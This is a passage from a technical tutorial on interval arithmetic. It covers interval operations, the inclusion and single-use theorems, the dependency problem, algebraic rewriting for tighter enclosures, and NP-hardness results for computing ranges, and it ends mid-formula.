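# Proving range bounds with interval arithmetic: repeated variables, derivatives, bisection and neural networks

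## What interval arithmetic computes and when it proves a bound

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. The user supplies a formula, along with lower and upper limits for each variable. The calculation returns a lower and an upper limit for the result, and every value the formula can take within those ranges lies between them. Revol (2025), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs*, says the method was first used for rounding errors and uncertain physical data, and later for calculations on whole sets of inputs.

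People later used interval arithmetic to prove bounds. Suppose someone wants to show that a function never exceeds 5 when its input is between 0 and 1. A single interval calculation can cover every input in that range, whereas testing a million of them would leave infinitely many unchecked.

### Intervals, boxes and ranges

An interval [a, b] is the set of all real numbers from a to b, endpoints included, and its width is b − a. A single number c counts as the interval [c, c], so an expression can contain both numbers and intervals. For example, 2 + 3 × [4, 5] is [14, 17].

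When there are several variables, each has its own interval, and the set of all combinations of their values is called a box. If x lies in [0, 2] and y in [4, 5], the box is a rectangle in the plane, and adding a third variable makes it a rectangular block. The variables in a box are independent, so every value of x can occur with every value of y. A disc is not a box, because the possible values of y depend on x. The same is true of a diagonal line, where x determines y.

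The range of a function on a box is the set of values the function takes there. For example, the range of x² on [1, 3] is [1, 9]. An enclosure is an interval that must contain the range but may be wider, so [1, 9] and [0, 10] are both enclosures here. The excess width of an enclosure is its width minus the width of the range. For [0, 10], it is 10 − 8 = 2.

Hladík (2022) notes in *Understanding and Using Interval Analysis* that provably no algorithm can compute the exact range of functions in general. The practical aim is therefore an enclosure only slightly wider than the range.

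### The elementary operations

The sum of two intervals is the set of all sums of a number from the first and a number from the second, and the other operations follow the same pattern. There are infinitely many such pairs, but the endpoints alone determine the answer:

| Operation | Result for [a, b] and [c, d] | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | [a + c, b + d] | [1, 3] + [2, 5] = [3, 8] |
| Difference | [a − d, b − c] | [1, 3] − [2, 5] = [−4, 1] |
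| Product | smallest to largest of ac, ad, bc, bd | [−1, 2] × [3, 4] = [−4, 8] |
| Quotient (0 not in [c, d]) | smallest to largest of a/c, a/d, b/c, b/d | [1, 3] / [2, 4] = [1/4, 3/2] |

Subtraction pairs each interval's lower endpoint with the other's upper endpoint, because a difference is smallest when the first number is as small as possible and the second is as large as possible. For multiplication, if one factor is fixed, the product changes linearly with the other, so its extremes lie at the ends of that other factor's interval. The same holds with the factors swapped, so only the four products of endpoints need to be compared. Which of them are smallest and largest depends on the signs of the endpoints. In the example, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8.

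Division requires a divisor interval that excludes zero, because 1/y is unbounded near zero. Some software uses extended rules that return unbounded intervals, so 1/[−1, 2] becomes all numbers up to −1 and all numbers from 1/2 upward.

Other standard functions work in much the same way. The exponential and the square root are increasing, so their values at the two endpoints give the range. The sine needs more care because it can peak inside an interval. On [π/6, 2π/3] its range is [1/2, 1], and it reaches the upper end at π/2.

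Kearfott stresses in *Interval Computations* that each of the four interval operations gives the exact range of the corresponding operation on real numbers. A single operation on two independent quantities therefore produces no excess width. Excess width can appear when operations are combined.

### From single operations to whole expressions

Interval arithmetic bounds a longer formula by replacing each elementary operation with its interval version. The result is the formula's natural interval extension. *Interval analysis* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) gives the example x/(1 − x) with x in [2, 3]. The subtraction gives 1 − [2, 3] = [−2, −1], and the division then gives the enclosure [2, 3]/[−2, −1] = [−3, −1]. The function rises steadily from −2 at x = 2 to −3/2 at x = 3, so its range is [−2, −3/2]. The enclosure has width 2 and the range has width 1/2, so the excess width is 3/2.

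The natural interval extension is defined for an expression, not for the function that the expression computes. Van Emden and Moa (2007) stress this distinction in *The Fundamental Theorems of Interval Analysis*. They define an expression as a string of symbols that is either a variable, an operation symbol followed by an expression, or an operation symbol between two expressions. A function is a map from inputs to outputs, so counting how often a variable occurs makes sense only for an expression. Many different expressions compute the same function, and their natural interval extensions can give different enclosures.

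All of those enclosures are still correct by the inclusion theorem, which Hladík traces to a 1966 book by the American mathematician Ramon Moore. Let f be the function that an expression computes, and let F(X) be the interval that the expression's natural interval extension gives on a box X. If no divisor interval in the computation contains zero, then F(X) contains f(x) for every point x in X.

The proof compares the ordinary calculation at an arbitrary point x in the box X with the interval calculation on X. Each variable's value lies in that variable's interval because x is in the box, and each constant lies in its own interval of width zero. If the values of u and v at x lie in the intervals U and V computed for them, then the value of u × v lies in U × V, which by definition contains every product of a number in U and a number in V. The same reasoning applies to every other operation.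 By induction, the value of each part of the expression, including the whole expression, lies in the interval computed for it. Since x was arbitrary, F(X) contains the entire range.

The argument assumes only that u and v each lie in their own interval. It doesn't use the fact that both come from the same x. This makes the theorem easy to prove, and it is also why interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x − x on [0, 1].

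Hladík proves the theorem slightly differently, using a property called inclusion isotonicity, which means that if one box lies inside another, the interval computed on the smaller box lies inside the interval computed on the larger. A single point x in X is a box of width zero, on which the interval calculation returns f(x), so f(x) lies inside F(X). The property also guarantees that narrowing the inputs can never make an enclosure worse.

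### What a check proves, and what a failed check leaves open

To prove that f(x) ≤ b for every x in a box, we compute an enclosure of f on the box and check that its upper end is at most b. This is enough because the enclosure contains every value f takes on the box. Lower bounds work the same way with the lower end. To prove that f(x) ≤ g(x), we enclose the difference f(x) − g(x) and check that the upper end is at most 0. The difference repeats x even if f and g each contain it only once.

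Interval arithmetic gives the enclosure [−3, −1] for x/(1 − x) on [2, 3]. To prove that the function never exceeds some bound, we check that the upper end of the enclosure, −1, is no greater than that bound. The check succeeds for a bound of −1. The function's largest value is actually −1.5, at x = 3, so a bound of −1.2 is also true, but the check fails because −1 is greater than −1.2. The check also fails for a bound of −1.7, which is false. A failed check therefore doesn't show whether the claim is true or false.

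A failed check therefore does not by itself refute the bound. Refuting a bound normally takes a counterexample, a specific point where the function exceeds b. But if even the lower end of the enclosure lies above b, the function exceeds b everywhere on the box. For example, the claim that x/(1 − x) never exceeds −4 on [2, 3] is false because every value is at least −3.

The check proves a bound only if the bound differs from the true maximum or minimum by at least the enclosure's overshoot at that end. Here the enclosure's upper end is −1 and the true maximum is −1.5, so an upper bound must be at least 0.5 above the maximum. Excess width at the other end doesn't affect the check. In Kearfott's example, x(x − 1) on [0, 1], interval evaluation gives [0, 1] × [−1, 0] = [−1, 0], while the range is [−1/4, 0]. The enclosure is four times as wide as the range, but it still proves the tightest possible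 upper bound, 0. It does not prove that x(x − 1) stays above −1/2, which is also true.

A method is sound if it never reports a false bound as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property in its class, for instance every bound f(x) ≤ b with f from a given family of expressions. Evaluating f with interval arithmetic and comparing the result with b is sound, by the inclusion theorem, but it is not complete, as the example with the bound of −1.2 showed. That calculation ends after two operations, so extra time would not change the result.

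Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program could return the interval from −∞ to ∞ for every expression. Such a program would never prove a finite bound. Sampling can disprove an upper bound b by finding one point with a value above b, but it does not prove the bound even if a million sampled points have values below b.

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, and computers store numbers to a limited number of digits. To keep the guarantee, programs use outward rounding: they round each computed lower endpoint down and each upper endpoint up, so that the stored interval still contains the exact one. Revol puts the resulting widening, for a number x and a precision of p binary digits, at the order of 2^−p times the size of x, which in standard double precision is about one part in 10^16. This widening is of a different kind from the excess width of 3/2 above, which would remain on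 a computer with perfect accuracy, and it is usually far smaller. (Rounding inside a neural network that someone wants to bound is a separate matter from rounding in the program that computes the bound.)

### Origins and use in mathematical proofs

The idea of bounding a number between two computed limits goes back at least to Archimedes, who used polygons inside and outside a circle to show that π lies between 223/71 and 22/7. Several twentieth-century authors wrote down rules for calculating with intervals, but the modern subject begins with two people in the 1950s. One was Teruo Sunaga in Tokyo, who wrote a master's thesis on the topic in 1956 and summarised its results in *Theory of an Interval Algebra and Its Application to Numerical Analysis* (1958). Anguelov and Markov (2018), in *60th Anniversary of the Seminal Paper on Interval Analysis and Computations*, point out that Sunaga's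 work already included directed rounding.

Moore dated his own idea to the spring of 1958, when he worked at the aerospace company Lockheed. *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore* (Hansen, 2001) lists reports from 1959, a Stanford dissertation of November 1962 and the 1966 book *Interval Analysis*. It is unclear how much Moore owed to Sunaga. Anguelov and Markov write that Sunaga's paper reached Moore and his supervisor soon after it appeared, but their source is a private communication. Alefeld and Mayer write that Sunaga's results drew little attention until Moore's book came out.

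Overly wide intervals were a known problem early on. In the memorial article *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster recall Moore readily admitting that the interval version of Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, gave surprisingly wide bounds.

Mathematicians have since used interval calculations in proofs of well-known conjectures. Warwick Tucker used them to prove that the Lorenz equations, a famous small system of differential equations, have a strange attractor. This is an intricate set that nearby solutions approach and then move around chaotically. His result solved the fourteenth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems.

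The Kepler conjecture of 1611 is closer to the plain task of showing f(x) ≤ b. It states that no packing of equal balls is denser than the greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74.05% of space. Thomas Hales published a proof in 2005. Hladík describes one part of the original proof, which gives a score to each of about 5,000 graphs and requires that no score exceed 8. Interval calculations proved this bound, although one graph scores about 7.9997. An enclosure that overestimated that score by 0.0004 would not have proved the bound for that graph.

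## Why a repeated variable makes the answer too wide

For every x in [0, 1], the expression x − x equals 0, so its range is the single point 0, but interval subtraction gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. For any interval [a, a + w], the lower end of the result is a − (a + w) = −w and the upper end is (a + w) − a = w. The enclosure [−w, w] therefore has width 2w, while the range still has width 0.

Araya, Neveu and Trombettoni (2011), in *An Interval Extension Based on Occurrence Grouping*, point out that x − y gives the same interval as x − x when x and y each lie in [0, 1]. The interval is exact for x − y, which equals 1, for example, at x = 1 and y = 0. For x − x to equal 1, x would have to be 1 in one place and 0 in the other.

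Multiplication has the same problem. For x · x on [−1, 1], the products of endpoints are 1 and −1, so the enclosure is [−1, 1], although no real number has a negative square. The lower end comes from −1 × 1, which again needs two different values of x. Squaring as a single operation uses the same value for both factors, so its interval version gives [0, 1]. *Introduction to Interval Arithmetic*, in the manual for the numerical computing program GNU Octave, shows the difference on [−1, 3], where squaring gives [0, 9] and multiplying x by itself gives [−3, 9]. On [1, 3], however, both give [1, 9], so a repeated variable does not always cause excess width.

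### One variable treated as several

Giving every occurrence of a variable its own name turns x − x into x₁ − x₂, and x/(1 − x) into x₁/(1 − x₂). Each copy ranges over the whole interval of the original variable, independently of the other copies. If all the operations in the original expression are continuous on the box, its natural interval extension is the exact range of the renamed expression. Araya and colleagues credit this result to Moore.

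The original expression uses only the points where all copies of a variable are equal. If x appears twice and ranges over [0, 1], the renamed expression is evaluated over a square, and the original only over its diagonal. The enclosure is correct because the square contains the diagonal, but it is often too wide because the renamed expression can take larger or smaller values off the diagonal. This overestimation is called the dependency problem. Dawood and Dawood (2019), in *A Logical Formalization of the Notion of Interval Dependency*, count treating occurrences independently as a strength of interval arithmetic because it guarantees a correct enclosure, but they concede that the enclosure may be too wide to be useful.

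Interval arithmetic gives the enclosure [−3, −1] for x/(1 − x) on [2, 3] because it treats the two occurrences of x as separate variables. The renamed expression x₁/(1 − x₂) equals −3 at x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and −1 at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3. Neither point lies on the diagonal x₁ = x₂, where the renamed expression matches the original.

Two expressions for the same function can also give different enclosures. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, and expressions that agree on the diagonal, where all occurrences have the same value, may differ everywhere else. Xu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *A Dataset of Nonlinear Equations for Subdivision*, attribute this effect to the dependency problem.

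### The single-use theorem

In a single-use expression, each variable occurs only once. Giving each occurrence its own name then changes only the letters, so the natural interval extension gives the exact range. This is the single-use theorem, also due to Moore.

The rule about copies follows from the theorem. The interval calculation uses only the interval at each occurrence, so its steps are the same for an expression and its renamed version. The renamed version is a single-use expression, so if the calculation is exact for all such expressions, it gives the exact range of the renamed version.

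The proof is by induction on the structure of the expression. The calculation gives the exact range of a single variable, which is its whole interval, and of a constant, which is its one value.

Now suppose that an operation g combines two parts, u and v, and that the theorem holds for each part, so the computed intervals U and V are the exact ranges of u and v. For any s in U and t in V, some values of the variables in u make u equal to s, and some values of the variables in v make v equal to t. No variable occurs in both parts, so the box contains a point that combines these values, and the whole expression equals g(s, t) there.

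Every number g(s, t) is therefore a value of the expression. Hickey, Ju and van Emden prove in *Interval Arithmetic* that these numbers form a closed bounded interval when g is continuous, so the computed interval consists of exactly these numbers. By the inclusion theorem, the computed interval also contains the whole range, so it equals the range. The same argument works with u alone for an operation on one part, such as the exponential.

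When a variable is repeated, the proof fails at the step that combines the two choices, because they can require different values of that variable. In x − x, s = 1 requires x = 1, and t = 0 requires x = 0.

The theorem also needs every division to be valid. Walster, in *Moore's Single-Use-Expression Theorem on Extended Real Intervals*, lists this among Moore's conditions and notes that the theorem can fail when ∞ and −∞ count as numbers. It can also fail when the range of an intermediate step has a gap. In 1/(1/x) on [−1, 2], x occurs once, but 1/x takes only values up to −1 and from 1/2 upward. A program that stores one interval must fill the gap, which gives the whole number line. The second division then gives the whole line again, although 1/(1/x) equals x wherever it is defined.

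If each variable appears only once in a formula, one pass through it finds the exact range. But Araya and colleagues note that computing the exact range of a polynomial with repeated variables is NP-hard, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

### When repeats do no harm

For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives x + x the range [0, 2], which is exact. If we treat the two occurrences of x as separate variables, the sum x₁ + x₂ is smallest when both are 0 and largest when both are 1. In both cases x₁ = x₂, so x + x also reaches these values.

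The same reasoning covers every expression whose value rises when any one occurrence of x rises and the others stay fixed. On [a, b], the renamed expression has its minimum where all copies equal a and its maximum where all copies equal b, so the enclosure is [f(a), f(b)], the exact range. If the value instead falls as each occurrence rises, the enclosure is [f(b), f(a)], also exact. With several variables, all occurrences of the same variable must affect the value in the same direction, but that direction may differ between variables.

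For example, x³ + x on [0.5, 2] gives [0.125, 8] + [0.5, 2] = [0.625, 10]. The endpoints are the function's values at 0.5 and 2. Araya and colleagues use x³ − x on the same interval, where raising the x in the cube raises the value and raising the other x lowers it. The enclosure is [0.125 − 2, 8 − 0.5] = [−1.875, 7.5], while the range is about [−0.385, 6]. (The paper misprints the lower end of the enclosure as −1.975.)

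The more nearly the opposing effects of the repeated variable cancel, the wider the enclosure is relative to the range. If a and b are positive and x lies in an interval of width w, interval arithmetic gives ax − bx an enclosure of width (a + b)w, while the range has width |a − b|w. The enclosure is twice as wide as the range for 3x − x and 199 times as wide for 100x − 99x.

An occurrence of a variable may also increase the result on part of the interval and decrease it on the rest. In another example from Araya and colleagues, −x³ + 2x² + 14x on [−2, 1], the term −x³ falls as x rises, 14x rises, and 2x² first falls and then rises. The enclosure is [−29, 30], and the range is about [−13.18, 15]. The lower end of the enclosure, −29, is the sum of −x³ at x = 1, 2x² at x = 0 and 14x at x = −2.

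The two occurrences of x in x(1 − x) also have opposite effects on the result. Kosheleva, Kreinovich and Sriboonchitta (2017) work through this example on [0, 1] in *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact*. The subtraction gives 1 − [0, 1] = [0, 1], and the multiplication gives [0, 1] × [0, 1] = [0, 1]. The function is 0 at both ends of the interval and peaks at 1/4 when x = 1/2, so its range is [0, 0.25] and the computed interval is 0.75 too wide. Rewriting the expression so that x occurs only once removes the excess.

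Only the upper end of that enclosure is wrong. In x₁(1 − x₂), the value 1 requires the two copies to differ, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, whereas the value 0 occurs when both are 0. Hansen (1997), in *Sharpness in Interval Computations*, gives a procedure for this kind of check. A program records which endpoints of the input each step uses, and can then determine whether an endpoint of the result is exact.

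### Why more digits do not help

Interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x − x on [0, 1]. A computer can calculate the endpoints, 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, exactly, so extra precision would not narrow the result. Hickey and colleagues name repeated variables, rather than rounding, as the main cause of wide results.

More digits do help when the input is a single number that the computer cannot store exactly. If a program represents π by the interval [3.14, 3.15], it computes π − π as [−0.01, 0.01]. With the interval [3.14159, 3.14160], it gets [−0.00001, 0.00001]. The result is still twice as wide as the input, but the extra digits make the input narrower.

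*Fast Real Evaluation Through Sound Mixed-Precision Tuning* (2024) describes a common strategy that relies on this. The program evaluates an expression with interval arithmetic and, if the result is too wide, repeats the calculation at higher precision. This strategy cannot remove the excess width from a range problem, because the claim to be proved fixes the input interval, and an interval such as [0, 1] has width 1 at any precision.

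### Cancelling and factoring with intervals

In ordinary algebra, x − x = 0 because −x is the additive inverse of x, but an interval of positive width has no additive inverse. When two intervals are added, their widths add, so the sum has width 0 only if both intervals do. Subtracting an interval therefore does not undo adding it. For example, [2, 3] + [0, 1] = [2, 4], but [2, 4] − [0, 1] = [1, 4]. Alefeld and Mayer note that these intervals also have no multiplicative inverse, so [1, 2]/[1, 2] is [1/2, 2] and not 1.

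For intervals, the distributive law a(b + c) = ab + ac holds only in a weaker form, called subdistributivity: A(B + C) always lies inside AB + AC, but the two need not be equal. Containment holds because every value a(b + c) equals ab + ac, which is in AB + AC. The two intervals can differ because AB + AC also includes sums that use one number from A in the first product and a different one in the second.

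The course note *Single Use Expressions, Optimizing Compilers, and Rounding* gives an example with a in [−1, 1], b in [1, 2] and c in [−2, −1]. Evaluating ab + ac gives [−2, 2] + [−2, 2] = [−4, 4]. Evaluating a(b + c) gives [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] = [−1, 1], which is exact because each variable occurs once.

Alefeld and Mayer list two cases in which the ordinary distributive law holds: when A is a single number, and when B and C lie on the same side of 0. In the second case, the repetition of a is harmless because raising either occurrence in ab + ac moves the value in the same direction, up if b and c are positive and down if they are negative. In the course note's example, b is positive and c is negative, so the two occurrences of a have opposite effects.

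### Dependence, cancellation and wrapping

In *Taylor forms*, Neumaier (2002) distinguishes three sources of excess width: dependence, cancellation and wrapping. Dependence means that at least one variable occurs more than once, and Neumaier treats cancellation and wrapping as special forms of it.

Dependence can cause moderate excess width without much cancellation. Neumaier's example is 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) on a small interval around 0. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], the enclosure is about [0.383, 0.635] and the range is about [0.433, 0.585]. Neumaier's overestimation factor, the percentage by which the enclosure is wider than the range, is about 66% here.

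Cancellation occurs when a sum or difference is much smaller than its terms. Interval arithmetic still adds the widths of the terms' intervals. For 100x − 99x, which equals x, the computed interval is 19,800% wider than the true range.

Wrapping builds up over a long chain of operations that depend on only a few variables. Kearfott explains that it happens because the image of a box is generally not a box, so the smallest box around the image contains extra points. Suppose x and y each lie in [−1, 1], and we rotate this square by 45 degrees. The smallest box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide in each direction. If we rotate that box by 45 degrees and enclose the result in another box, the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight rotations, the original square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

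When we write two rotations as one formula, x appears twice in the first coordinate, ((x − y) − (x + y))/2, which equals −y. The two occurrences of x should cancel, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and gives [−2, 2] instead of the true range, [−1, 1]. The same problem arises in neural networks when a verifier encloses each layer's output in a box before bounding the next layer.

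Wrapping also magnifies rounding errors, and Neumaier warns that this can make the final bounds meaningless even when the initial data are exact. Higher precision then reduces the error.

### Finding the cause of a wide enclosure

An enclosure may be wide because its excess width is large or because the range itself is wide. Evaluating the function at a few points helps to tell which. Each value belongs to the range, and if the function is continuous on the box, the whole interval between the smallest and largest values lies inside the range and gives an inner estimate of it.

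Sampling x(1 − x) at 0, 1/2 and 1 gives the values 0, 1/4 and 0, so its range on [0, 1] must contain [0, 1/4]. Interval arithmetic gives the enclosure [0, 1], whose lower end is exact and whose upper end is too high by at most 3/4. This enclosure is too wide to prove that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3, but no sample exceeds 0.3, so it makes sense to look for a tighter one.

When the inner estimate nearly matches the enclosure, the excess width must be small. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the samples may have missed a peak. *Improving interval enclosures* (Neumaier, 2015) recommends using the function's slope at the middle of the box to build a straight-line approximation, then sampling the function at the corners where that approximation is smallest and largest. This often gives a good inner estimate, but it does badly on x(1 − x). The slope at x = 1/2 is 0, and both ends of the interval give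 the value 0, so the two samples miss the peak between them.

A numerical optimiser can search for higher and lower values. In *Interval dependency*, a guide to pyuncertainnumber (a Python package for uncertain quantities), an optimiser finds an upper end of about 0.24999998 for x(1 − x). This is slightly below the true maximum of 0.25, so it is not a valid upper bound.

If the gap remains large, the next step is to check, for each occurrence of a repeated variable, whether raising that occurrence alone would raise or lower the value of the expression. Minus signs are a useful clue but not conclusive. The expression x/(1 + x) has no minus sign, yet raising the x in the numerator raises the value and raising the x in the denominator lowers it. On [0, 1] its enclosure is [0, 1], while its range is [0, 1/2]. The expression x − (1 − x) has two minus signs, but raising either occurrence of x raises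 the value, and its enclosure on [0, 1] is exactly its range, [−1, 1].

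## Rewriting the expression, and when that cannot work

The easiest way to remove excess width is to rewrite the expression algebraically. If we can rewrite it so that each variable occurs once, interval arithmetic gives the exact range, by the single-use theorem. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (2007) gives a small example, the claim that 2x − x is never negative on [0, 1]. Evaluating the expression as written gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which includes negative numbers and so doesn't prove the claim. Simplifying it to x first gives [0, 1], which does.

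### Three rewritings that give the exact range

Completing the square turns x(1 − x) into 1/4 − (x − 1/2)², where x occurs once. On [0, 1], x − 1/2 lies in [−1/2, 1/2], its square lies in [0, 1/4], and subtracting that from 1/4 gives the exact range, [0, 1/4]. This proves that x(1 − x) ≤ 0.3 on [0, 1]. The original form gives the enclosure [0, 1], which is too wide to prove it.

The same step works for every quadratic in one variable. Kosheleva and colleagues rewrite ax² + bx + c as a(x − p)² + q, with p = −b/(2a) and q = c − b²/(4a). The program has to compute the square as a single operation. If it multiplies x − 1/2 by itself instead, it gets [−1/4, 1/4] for the square and [0, 1/2] for the result. Algebra can also widen the enclosure. For example, multiplying out x(1 − x) gives x − x², whose enclosure is [−1, 1].

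When a variable appears in both the numerator and the denominator of a fraction, the aim is to remove it from one of them. On [1, 2], x/(1 + x) gives [1, 2]/[2, 3] = [1/3, 1]. The equivalent expression 1 − 1/(1 + x) gives 1 − [1/3, 1/2] = [1/2, 2/3], which is the exact range.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the same variable can help too. With both variables in [1, 2], x₁/(x₁ + x₂) as written gives [1, 2]/[2, 4] = [1/4, 1]. Dividing through by x₁ gives 1/(1 + x₂/x₁). The inner quotient lies in [1/2, 2], so the denominator lies in [3/2, 3] and the result is [1/3, 2/3], again the exact range.

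### When a rewriting is valid

The two forms must agree at every point of the box. For x/(1 + x) this is easy to check, because both forms have the same denominator, which must not be zero. The third example adds a condition: the new form divides by x₁, so x₁ must not be zero either. If x₁ lies in [0, 1] and x₂ in [1, 2], the original fraction makes sense everywhere, but x₂/x₁ does not. We can divide by x₂ instead and use 1 − 1/(1 + x₁/x₂), which gives the exact range, [0, 1/2]. (These identities hold for exact real numbers; a program that rounds may get different values from the two forms.)

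Interval arithmetic can check such conditions, since a denominator whose enclosure excludes zero is never zero on the box. *Combining E-Graphs with Abstract Interpretation* (Coward, Constantinides and Drane, 2022) uses this idea in an automatic rewriting tool, which stores many equivalent expressions compactly in a data structure called an e-graph. The tool applies 39 rewriting rules, some of them conditional. For example, it replaces a/b with 1/(b/a) only if the enclosures of a and b both exclude zero. A tighter enclosure may show that another denominator is never zero, which permits further rewriting.

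The program also combines the enclosures from different forms. Each of them contains the range, so their intersection does too. For x in [0, 1] and y in [1, 2], Coward and his co-authors compare three forms of one function:

| Form | Enclosure |
|---|---|
| 1 − 2y/(x + y) | [−3, 1/3] |
| (x − y)/(x + y) | [−2, 0] |
| 2x/(x + y) − 1 | [−1, 1] |

The intersection is [−1, 0], the exact range, which none of the three forms gives alone. The single-use form 1 − 2/(1 + x/y) gives it by itself. On 40 benchmark expressions, Coward and colleagues found that rewriting reduced the enclosure to 85% of its original width on average. In a few cases it removed nearly all the width, so the gain depends heavily on the expression.

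### A polynomial that no rewriting makes exact

For some functions, no way of writing the expression gives the exact range on every box. Kosheleva and colleagues prove this for x₁³ − x₁x₂, even if whole-number powers count as single operations. With x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ = 1, the range is about [−0.385, 0], but the expression as written gives [−1, 1]. Factoring it as x₁(x₁² − x₂) gives [0, 1] × [−1, 0] = [−1, 0], which corrects the upper bound but leaves the lower bound too low.

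The proof uses the way the endpoints of an enclosure depend on the endpoints of the input intervals. A function is piecewise rational if its value at each point matches one of a finite list of rational functions (ratios of polynomials). For example, the lower endpoint of [a, b] × [c, d] is piecewise rational because it is always ac, ad, bc or bd. Interval addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, minimum, maximum and whole-number powers all have piecewise rational endpoints. Composing piecewise rational functions gives another piecewise rational function. So if an expression is built from these operations, the endpoints of its natural interval extension are piecewise rational functions of the input endpoints.

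The true range of x₁³ − x₁x₂ does not fit this pattern. Let x₁ range over [0, 1] and let x₂ be a single number between 1 and 3. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3x₁² − x₂, which is zero at x₁ = √(x₂/3). This point lies in [0, 1], and the function has its minimum there. Substituting it gives the lower end of the range:

−(2/(3√3)) · x₂^(3/2)

Kosheleva and her co-authors say this is clearly not piecewise rational, which can be proved by contradiction. If it were, one rational function R from the finite list would match it at infinitely many values of x₂. Then R² would equal (4/27)x₂³ at infinitely many points, and so everywhere R is defined. This is impossible because the degree of R² (the degree of its numerator minus that of its denominator) is even, while x₂³ has degree 3.

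This is the simplest such polynomial in several respects. The range of any polynomial in one variable has piecewise rational ends, because each end is either the value at an endpoint or the value at an interior peak or trough, which is a constant. A polynomial with a single term is a single-use expression if powers count as operations. At the maximum of a quadratic in n variables, each variable is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or at a point where the corresponding derivative is zero. These conditions are linear equations, so Kosheleva and colleagues can solve them for each of the 3ⁿ combinations and obtain the maximum as a rational function. The obstacle therefore first appears at degree 3.

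The proof does not cover expressions with square roots, because the interval version of a square root has endpoints that are not piecewise rational. But allowing more operations does not solve the problem in general. Kosheleva and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that some function of three variables still has no exact form, even with additional smooth operations on one or two numbers.

The problem appears sooner when fewer operations are allowed. Hertling (1998), in *A Lower Bound for Range Enclosure in Interval Arithmetic*, considers expressions built only from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For some functions, no such expression has an excess width that shrinks faster than the square of the input's width. Kosheleva and colleagues credit Hertling with showing that x² has no exact form of this kind. The endpoints of its range are piecewise rational, though, so treating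 squaring as a single operation removes the difficulty.

These theorems concern one form that must work on every box. On a single fixed box, an exact form always exists. *Is It Possible to Have a Feasible Enclosure-Computing Method* (Michalak and Kreinovich, 2013) describes a construction that uses minimum and maximum to cut the computed interval down to the exact range. On [0, 1], for example, min(x(1 − x), 1/4) equals x(1 − x), and interval arithmetic gives it the exact range, [0, 1/4]. This rewriting can't be used to prove the bound, because we must already know that x(1 − x) ≤ 1/4 to justify it.

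### Why no fast method finds every range

A few lines of calculus give the range of x₁³ − x₁x₂, so the theorem about that polynomial limits only plain interval evaluation. In 1981 A. A. Gaganov proved that computing the exact range of a polynomial on a box is NP-hard, which limits every method. A fast algorithm for this task would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a belief usually written P ≠ NP.

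The variance of a list of numbers gives a short proof. In *Approximate Version of Interval Computation Is Still NP-Hard*, Kreinovich and Kosheleva start from the partition problem, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether positive whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ can be split into two groups with equal sums. They let each xᵢ range over [−sᵢ, sᵢ] and consider the variance of x₁, …, xₙ, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average.

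The average of the squares is at most S = (s₁² + … + sₙ²)/n, so the variance cannot exceed S. The variance equals S exactly when every xᵢ is sᵢ or −sᵢ and the xᵢ add up to 0. The maximum is therefore S exactly when the sᵢ can be split into two groups with equal sums, one taken with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, so a fast algorithm for the range would also solve that problem fast.

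The numbers {1, 2, 3} split into {1, 2} and {3}, which have equal sums. Setting the variables to 1, 2 and −3 makes their average 0 and their variance 14/3, which is S. The numbers {1, 1, 3} have no equal split because their sum, 5, is odd. Their S is 11/3. The variance is a convex function, so its maximum lies at a corner of the box, where the squares average 11/3. The sum of the variables there is at least 1 in absolute value, as in 3 − 1 − 1, so the square of their average is at least 1/9. The maximum variance is therefore 11/3 − 1/9 = 32/9.

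Plain interval evaluation of the variance gives the upper end S in both cases, which is exact for {1, 2, 3} and too high by 1/9 for {1, 1, 3}. Deciding whether this upper end is exact therefore amounts to solving the partition problem. In *Are There Efficient Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Straightforward Interval Computations*, Kreinovich, Longpré and Buckley prove the related result that it is NP-hard to decide whether plain interval evaluation gives the exact range.

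The variance formula uses each variable only twice, once in the average of the squares and once in the square of the average. From this, Lorkowski concludes in *From Single to Double Use Expressions* that finding the range is NP-hard even if no variable occurs more than twice. This follows if squaring counts as one operation, but if the squares were written as products, each variable would occur four times.

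### Approximate ranges are hard too

A proof often needs only a reasonably tight enclosure. But Kreinovich and Kosheleva prove that, for every k > 1, finding an enclosure at most k times as wide as the range is NP-hard. They raise the variance to a high power N. The variance is 0 when every xᵢ is 0, so the range of the new polynomial starts at 0. If an equal split exists, the range ends at Sᴺ. If not, the maximum variance is slightly below S, and a large enough N brings the upper end below Sᴺ/k. An enclosure at most k times as wide as the range is therefore narrower than Sᴺ exactly when no equal split exists. For {1, 1, 3} and k = 2, N = 23 is enough, because (32/33)²³ is about 0.49.

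This argument has a gap. N must grow roughly in proportion to S, and S can be enormous even when the sᵢ are short to write down. If the sᵢ have 100 digits, the product of N factors is far too long to write out. Restricting the argument to small sᵢ would not help, because the partition problem is easy for small numbers.

The theorem is still true, and a polynomial from Gaganov's line of proof repairs the argument. Traylor and Kreinovich (1995), in *A bright side of NP-hardness of interval computations*, explain how to build this polynomial from a logical formula, which is a list of clauses such as "v₁ or not v₂". The NP-hard question is whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. They replace each v by a variable x in [0, 1] and each "not v" by 1 − x, multiply within each clause, and add the products. For example, the clauses "v₁ or v₂" and "v₁ or not v₂" give x₁x₂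 + x₁(1 − x₂).
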